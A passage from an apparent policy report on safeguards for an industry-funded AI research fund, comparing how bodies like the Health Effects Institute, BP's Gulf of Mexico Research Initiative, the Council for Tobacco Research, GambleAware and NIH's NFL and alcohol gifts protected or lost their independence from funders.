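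She attributes this to the cost of building advanced AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position can't easily ignore the people who might finance it next year, whatever is in its charter.

The conclusion is a little too sweeping, because companies don't disclose most of the profitable things they decide not to do. But events at OpenAI in 2023 support it. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but pressure from investors and employees reversed their decision in four days. Fried and Reiter treat the firing as a case of guardians doing too much, while the outcome fits Lévesque's view that market pressure prevails. The two accounts differ mainly on whether stronger guardians would help.

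Lévesque's explanation applies to a fund only if the fund also needs money. A fund that depends on instalments is in much the same position as a company between funding rounds, but one with a full endowment can annoy its donors without risking its funding.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that many AI companies will choose to install strong guardians. They expect that if only one or two do, rivals will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. They advise regulators not to rely on voluntary arrangements, a position close to Lévesque's. OpenAI's conditions exist because two attorneys general could have stopped a restructuring the company badly wanted.

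Both kinds of failure are more likely when the only remedy is drastic. Ben & Jerry's directors went from private disagreement to a public boycott, and OpenAI's went straight to firing the chief executive. People without a milder option may do nothing for years and then overreact. The invented fund could give its enforcers milder remedies.

| Breach | Who acts first | Remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
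| A payment is missing from the ledger | The auditor | Publishes the entry with a note | The independent directors replace the staff responsible |
| The fund signs a forbidden contract with Company A | An outside appointing body | Requires the fund to suspend payments | A court cancels the contract and orders repayment |
| Company A misses a promised gift | The independent directors | Demand payment and publish the demand | The attorney general or an appointing body sues if the directors won't |
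| The investment committee trades on an unpublished test | The auditor | Reports it to the securities regulator | A court removes the people responsible |
| The board tries to weaken a locked rule | The attorney general | Delays the change for 90 days | A court blocks it |

The auditor and the appointing bodies should be able to take the early steps without proving bad faith, because a short delay or an extra note in the ledger does little harm if they are wrong. Removing a director or cancelling a contract should require a court order. If a breach might let a company release a dangerous model, a judge could issue a temporary order within days and hear the full case later.

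## How industry-funded bodies fared in other sectors

Few industry-funded bodies have had safeguards as detailed as these. Most have relied on some mix of shared funding, outside reviewers and written promises of independence. Seven cases, from air pollution to gambling, show how these arrangements worked.

### The Health Effects Institute

Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions harm people. Neither side had trusted the other's research. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this account of its origins and rules comes from an interested party.

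The EPA pays half of HEI's core budget and the vehicle industry pays the other half, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010). GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 car and engine manufacturers among the funders. If they had split the industry's half equally, each would have paid about 2% of the core budget. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). With matching industry money, that would make a core budget of nearly $10 million a year.

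The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. A research committee chooses studies by competition, and a separate review committee examines the finished work. Researchers must report every analysis they performed, and HEI publishes all the results, positive and negative, with the review committee's commentary. HEI takes no position on policy because its board worries that people would see later findings as a defence of any position it took.

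The sponsors' opposed interests probably help as much as these rules do. The EPA would have a reason to object if vehicle makers tried to suppress an alarming result, and vehicle makers would object if the EPA tried to exaggerate one. A fund that only AI companies pay for lacks this check.

#### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project checked other researchers' work. In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised participants confidentiality.

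HEI arranged for a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to have full access to the data, which was not made public. The team checked the records for errors, repeated the original calculations and then tried other methods. In 2000 it put the difference in death rates at 28%, almost the same as the original figure. It also found that the effect was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide might explain part of the pattern in the cancer society's data.

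The result is good evidence of independence, because it strengthened the case for rules that would cost HEI's industry sponsors money. But Greenbaum notes that the EPA, industry and Congress had all called for the reanalysis. Suppressing it would have been very difficult, so it tested HEI's independence less than a study nobody was waiting for would have.

The reanalysis also didn't end the argument. In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data weren't public, which could have excluded the Six Cities study. It adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court threw it out within weeks.

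#### What HEI's structure leaves exposed

HEI's sponsors help set its priorities through a plan that it rewrites every five years, when they also decide whether to renew their funding. That gives them influence over which questions HEI studies, though not over the choice of researchers. The structure would also offer little protection if both sponsors wanted to avoid the same subject, such as emissions-test cheating that the EPA had missed.

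Some of HEI's caution has suited its industry sponsors. In 1999 one of its panels concluded that studies of railway workers weren't good enough to calculate the cancer risk from diesel exhaust, which made it harder for regulators to estimate that risk. In 2015 another panel judged newer studies of miners and truck drivers good enough. The first panel may have been right about the older data.

HEI has since extended the model to oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and a private foundation. An outside panel reviews applications and a research committee recommends which to fund. HEI Energy says the board then checks the procedures, independence and quality of the selection. The invented fund could divide the work the same way, so that company-appointed directors could ask whether the process was fair but couldn't replace one laboratory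 with another.

### BP and the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

BP's oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010. Five weeks later, with oil still escaping, the company pledged $500 million over ten years for independent research into the spill's effects. GoMRI (2015), the contract that governed the resulting Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, shows how a single company can fund research into its own accident and what powers it can keep.

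BP appointed half of the research board's 20 members, and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, which represents the five US Gulf states, appointed the other half. Members needed recognised research credentials and could not be BP employees or political appointees. BP asked Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, to chair the board, according to the University of South Florida.

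The board chose projects after outside scientists reviewed them. Its members couldn't apply for grants, although their universities could. Researchers generally didn't need BP's permission to publish and had to put their data in a shared database.

BP still had several kinds of leverage under the contract.

| Clause | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Removal | BP could dismiss any of its ten appointees at any time without giving a reason |
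| Voting | Without consensus, decisions needed 14 of 20 votes, so any seven members could block one |
| Subjects | The board needed BP's agreement to change the research themes |
| Unspent money | If the board couldn't agree on grants, the money left that year's budget, and BP could return it later or find another way to spend it on the initiative's goals |
| Payment | BP transferred the money each quarter and could withhold disputed amounts |
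| Duty | Members owed no fiduciary duty to the initiative when they approved or refused grants |
| Information | BP or the Alliance could ask for a briefing on the board's meetings lasting up to two days |

Some of these powers were stronger in combination. If seven of BP's appointees had voted together against a year's grants, they could have taken up to $50 million out of that year's budget, and BP would have had a large say over what happened to the money next. The contract required BP to consult the board and use the money for the initiative's goals, so the company couldn't have kept it, but it could have delayed its use.

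GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement*, a public summary of the contract, adds that BP and the Alliance jointly approved the content of calls for proposals. The five original themes were fairly broad, covering the oil's movement, its chemical breakdown, damage to wildlife and habitats, clean-up technology and public health. In 2013 the board approved a new version of the health theme that explicitly included behavioural and socioeconomic effects. BP must have accepted that change or waived its right to object.

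BP also gave away about a tenth of the pledge before the contract existed. BP (2010) listed early grants of $10 million each to the Northern Gulf Institute, the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the US National Institutes of Health, and $5 million each to Louisiana State University and a group of Alabama institutions. There was good reason to hurry, because nobody could have measured fresh oil a year later. A fund that may face an emergency could avoid the problem by appointing reviewers in advance.

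BP doesn't appear to have used its powers to block a project, and some of the research was unwelcome to it. For example, a study from the initiative's final year found that toxic oil had spread well beyond the area visible to satellites. But by then BP had settled the main government claims over the spill for about $20 billion, so such findings did it less harm than they would have in 2011.

The fixed total was the initiative's strongest protection. BP had signed a contract promising $500 million and had no right to reduce it if a paper embarrassed the company. But the contract did not adjust the amount for inflation. With 2% annual inflation, the last $50 million would have bought only what about $42 million bought at the start.

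A second research programme set up after the same accident had no BP appointees. When BP and Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, settled criminal charges, the US government directed $500 million to the National Academy of Sciences. *The Gulf Research Program* (National Academies, 2014) describes how the academy put the money into an endowment to be spent within 30 years. The settlement gave the companies no part in running the programme. As with Volkswagen's payments, the company had the least control where a court settlement decided who would hold the money.

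### The Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette companies created a research committee in the 1950s on the advice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The member companies funded it, and their representatives made up much of its board, according to SNAC, an archive catalogue.

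The council had a respectable method for choosing grants. A board of scientific advisers rated the applications, and the council's scientific director used the ratings to decide which to fund, according to *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). McAllister, the council's former research director, was testifying for the companies in a US government lawsuit. He had never worked for a tobacco company, and the advisers had included scientists from the government's National Cancer Institute.

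But the companies' lawyers had a second way to give out grants. The Los Angeles Times article *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) used internal documents to show that the lawyers had run a "special projects" division for years. They funded scientists whose work might help the companies in court, and the scientific advisers had no vote. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used similar documents to trace how lawyers helped select research and how the industry used it to influence policy.

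Even if McAllister's evidence about the ordinary grants is entirely accurate, it doesn't answer this criticism, because an honest panel protects only the money that passes through it. If the invented fund's chief executive could award even 5% of the grants budget without outside review, that would be $100 million a year, enough to fund many studies favorable to the industry.

Critics also complained that the ordinary grants went mainly to basic biology and not to research on whether smoking caused disease. McAllister disputed this at length. The dispute is hard to settle by looking at individual grants, because a study of how cancer cells make proteins can be excellent science and still pose no threat to a cigarette company. *The ‘snowball effect’* cites research showing that industry money can move whole fields towards subjects that suit the sponsors.

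The council published annual reports throughout, but the public learned about the lawyers' part mainly from leaked papers and lawsuits, decades after the council began. The companies agreed to disband it under their 1998 settlement with the US states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had used it in a long conspiracy to deceive the public about smoking.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

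Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the US, seemed to avoid most of the council's faults when it funded a new foundation in 2017. It promised $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation's board had no known direct links to the tobacco industry, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. This finding is more persuasive because Tobacco Tactics is a project of University of Bath academics who are among the foundation's main critics. The foundation's president, the former World Health Organization official Derek Yach, said that strict conflict-of-interest rules applied to the directors.

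The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World selected its own grantees and named them on its website and in its tax returns (Tobacco Tactics, *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*). Philip Morris International's Thai branch said the tobacco industry was "prohibited from having any influence" over how the foundation spent its money (The Nation, Thailand, *Philip Morris Thailand denies involvement*).

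Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, read the foundation's certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement and found several loopholes, particularly in the conflict-of-interest rules. The foundation also hadn't published its contracts, its salaries or the early correspondence between its founders. Their most important objection was that Philip Morris International and the future president had negotiated the foundation's purpose and leadership in private, with the company paying, which better rules couldn't fix later.

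The foundation's purpose was to help end smoking, partly by getting smokers to switch to products such as heated tobacco. PMI sells heated tobacco, so the foundation's success would help its business. Many health researchers believe that switching saves lives, and they may be right. But PMI didn't need to influence any grants once the foundation had adopted a purpose so close to PMI's commercial strategy.

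The World Health Organization and hundreds of public health groups refused to work with the foundation, according to *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. A boycott like this can make a body less independent, because the researchers most wary of the industry stop applying, leaving applicants who are more comfortable with industry money. In 2018 the foundation spent more on communications (about $7.6 million) than on research grants (about $6.5 million).

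PMI's long commitment was also weaker than it looked. The company ended the pledge in 2023 with a last payment of $122.5 million. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*, this was enough to fund the foundation at its existing level until 2029. That implies spending of about $20 million a year, a quarter of what PMI originally promised.

The final payment reduced PMI's leverage. The foundation put most of its remaining money into corporate and government bonds and in 2024 renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. Paying a lump sum at the start would have removed one of the better arguments made by PMI's critics, but not their objection to how PMI had chosen the foundation's purpose.

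### GambleAware and the gambling levy

Britain's gambling regulator used to require companies to give money each year to at least one organisation that worked on gambling harm. The regulator set no minimum amount, and the companies chose the recipients. GambleAware, a charity that ran public campaigns and paid for treatment, received most of the money.

GambleAware published what each company gave and chose which services to fund. But until 2016 its chair was Neil Goulden, who had run the bookmaker Gala Coral. The charity later appointed a chair from outside the industry, but its money still came from gambling companies. SBC News (2026) called the charity an easy target for political and media criticism. Whether or not the companies ever influenced a decision, they could have given their money to someone else the following year.

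The government replaced these payments with a compulsory levy in April 2025. Most online operators and gambling software companies pay 1.1% of the previous year's gross yield, which for an operator is roughly customers' stakes minus winnings paid out. Other businesses pay between 0.1% and 0.5%. An online company with a yield of £500 million owes £5.5 million regardless of what researchers find. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than double what GambleAware had been receiving.

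| Purpose | Share | Approximate amount | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | A health office in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | £24 million | Mostly UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body |

GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory levy, though SBC News reports that it wanted to keep its role in distributing the money. Its trustees instead decided to close the organisation by 31 March 2026.

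The change has been disruptive. GambleAware spent £8.3 million in its final year to keep services stable while the new public bodies made decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), which summarises the charity's last letter to MPs. In the letter, GambleAware also complained that the new system had no single lead body and no national strategy. GambleAware wasn't neutral, because it had lost its role to that system, but organisations waiting for money did face delays.

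The change ended some services. The software company Gamban said the English health office had stopped funding it because it was a limited company. A free service that combined Gamban's blocking software with self-exclusion and support sessions closed, and Gamban began charging users in England and Scotland. Excluding all companies is a simple protection against self-dealing, but here it also excluded a useful supplier.

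The levy also gives the government control of the research money, and Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports worries that research could become political. The government collects more than £3 billion a year in gambling taxes, so it too has a financial interest in gambling. It has promised a yearly report on the levy's finances and results. One year isn't enough to show whether the public bodies will pay for better work than GambleAware did, but it does show that companies can no longer reduce the funding when they are displeased.

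### Two gifts to the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. A separate charity, the Foundation for the NIH, collects private money for the agency's work and is supposed to keep donors out of scientific decisions. Two of its largest gifts from industries with a stake in the research went wrong, one early in the process and the other late.

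#### The NFL's brain research money

The National Football League (NFL) promised $30 million for brain research in 2012, soon after the suicide of the former player Junior Seau. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would choose the studies. In 2015 they chose a $16 million project led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league. The NFL refused to pay for it, so NIH used its own money.

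A 2016 report by Democratic staff of a congressional committee concluded that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice. The NFL denied this and said it had raised a fair concern about a conflict of interest, since Stern had publicly opposed its legal settlement with former players. The concern had some basis, but NIH was the right body to judge it.

NIH let the agreement lapse in August 2017 with $16 million unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research with $16M Unspent* (2017). The NFL then decided where the rest should go, giving $7.65 million to a Defense Department study of concussion in athletes and military cadets, the same amount to an NIH-funded study of head injuries, and $2.25 million to NIH's institute on ageing. Some of this money was new.

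These were serious projects that already had government funding and outside review, and the last gift came without restrictions. The league spent what it had promised, but after objecting to one researcher, it gained the power to choose among others. The invented fund could prevent this by requiring a company to hand over the whole gift before reviewers see any applications.

#### The alcohol industry and the drinking trial

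The second gift paid for a trial to test whether a daily drink protects the heart. Researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or older to have one drink a day or none, and compare how many developed heart disease or diabetes. NIH committed $20 million over ten years and other sources committed $67.7 million, according to BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018). Scientific American reported that five alcohol companies were supplying $67 million.

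A working group of NIH advisers found that, from 2013, NIH officials had early and frequent contact with the alcohol industry, apparently to persuade it to pay for a trial of moderate drinking (PBS, *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report*, 2018). The officials were also in close contact with Kenneth Mukamal, who became the trial's lead investigator. According to Medical Brief, the working group concluded that these contacts "effectively steered funding" to him, although NIH is supposed to award grants by competition.

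The trial's design seemed to favour the donors. It had too few participants and too short a follow-up to detect some of alcohol's harms, such as cancer, so it could have found a benefit for the heart while missing them. NIH ended its funding in June 2018, when the trial had enrolled only 105 people. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that "so many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked", as quoted in *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*. Mukamal's hospital described him as an experienced researcher and said it was committed to scientific integrity, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

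NIH also said its foundation had behaved properly, because officials had broken the rules before the foundation became involved. An intermediary can keep a donor from influencing a decision only if it gets involved before the decision is made. Officials and researchers who wanted $67 million had good reason to propose a trial the industry would like, so no company needed to dictate the design. A fund that raises money for particular projects runs the same risk, so it should log contact with a possible donor from the first conversation and settle the research question before anyone asks a company to pay for it.

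### Company sponsorship and study results

Many medical papers compare studies that companies paid for with studies that they didn't. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed much of this research for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Their 2017 update covered 75 papers, each comparing many studies of drugs or medical devices.

| Comparison of company-sponsored studies with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
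|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harm favoured the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that a favourable result was 27% more common in company-sponsored studies. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The *confidence interval* is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for harm is wide and includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the review doesn't show whether sponsorship affects those results.

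The difference in results doesn't prove that sponsorship caused it, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. A company may fund trials of drugs it already has good reason to expect will work, while public funders test more doubtful ones. The company's trials would then have more favourable results without any bias. But a company can also produce the same pattern by testing its drug against too low a dose of a rival's or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

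Company-sponsored studies were generally no worse than other studies on the usual checks of quality. They did about as well at assigning patients to treatments, and better at *blinding*, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. If sponsorship distorts the results, it probably does so more through the choice of question and comparison than through careless methods. An AI company could likewise pay for a rigorous test of something its model already does safely.

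Evidence from other industries is less consistent. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, compared studies of drinking's links to heart disease, strokes and death. They found no sign of a funding effect except for strokes. In studies with possible industry funding, drinkers had a 12% lower risk of stroke, while in the others they had a 7% higher risk that could have been due to chance. *The emperor has no clothes* reports that all the reviews of alcohol and heart disease with connections to industry funding found light drinking beneficial, while the wider literature was mixed.

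The Cochrane review compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with studies paid for by others. It therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two groups would disappear if the manufacturer's money passed through an independent fund.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Funders with opposed interests | Payment the companies couldn't stop | Board independent of the companies | Outside choice of grantees | Public record | What happened |
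|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Yes, the EPA and vehicle makers | No, renewals every five years | Partly, both sponsors agree on it | Yes | All results | Confirmed a study that was costly for its industry sponsors |
| Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | No, BP alone | Mostly, a ten-year contract | Half | Yes, after the first $50 million | Results and data | Lasted its full term and published unwelcome findings |
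| Council for Tobacco Research | No, cigarette companies | No | No | Only for ordinary grants | Annual reports that concealed the lawyers' role | Disbanded after lawsuits |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | No, PMI alone | No, PMI ended it early | Formally yes | Yes, but within a purpose PMI had negotiated | Grants, but not contracts or early letters | Many health groups refused to work with it |
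| GambleAware before the levy | No, gambling companies | No | Not at first, later more so | Yes | Donations and grants | Closed when a levy replaced it |
| NFL gift to NIH | No, the NFL alone | No | Yes, a government agency | Yes, until the NFL refused to pay | The dispute reached the press | The NFL redistributed $16.3 million |
| Alcohol gift to NIH | Partly, NIH and five companies | No, not before the trial ended | Yes, a government agency | No, officials favoured one team | Early contacts stayed private | NIH ended the trial |

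Most clearly, the two better cases both had outsiders choose the grantees, and both also let researchers publish results that the companies disliked. The NFL's gift shows that having outsiders choose isn't enough by itself. The league still had the money, so it could undo the reviewers' decision.

Shared funding seems to help when the funders want different things. The Council for Tobacco Research had several funders, but they were all cigarette companies facing the same lawsuits. The Health Effects Institute's funders were a regulator and the industry it regulated. The Global Fund's separate voting groups for donors and recipients rely on a similar opposition of interests.

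A fixed commitment may make up for having a single funder. BP was the Gulf initiative's only funder, but a contract committed it to a fixed sum, whereas PMI and the NFL were able to leave. HEI had shared funding, but it had to be renewed regularly. Neither the Gulf initiative nor HEI had both shared funding and a fixed commitment, so their records can't show how much each protection contributes or whether a fund with both would do better.

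The cases are also skewed toward bodies that caused a scandal or that others hold up as models, because people write about those. An ordinary fund that quietly avoided awkward research for 20 years would probably go unnoticed. The evidence is uneven too. Lawsuits made millions of pages of internal tobacco documents public, while much of what outsiders know about HEI and the Gulf initiative comes from their own rules and presentations. Those two bodies might look worse if outsiders could read similar documents about them.

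The safeguards were also adopted together, often because of the donor's situation. BP had just caused one of the largest oil spills in history, and few people would have believed research that it controlled. Vehicle makers needed studies that the EPA would accept. Companies in that position may both agree to stronger safeguards and interfere less, because interference would ruin the credibility they are paying for. An AI company that felt less need for credibility could adopt the same rules but try harder to evade them.
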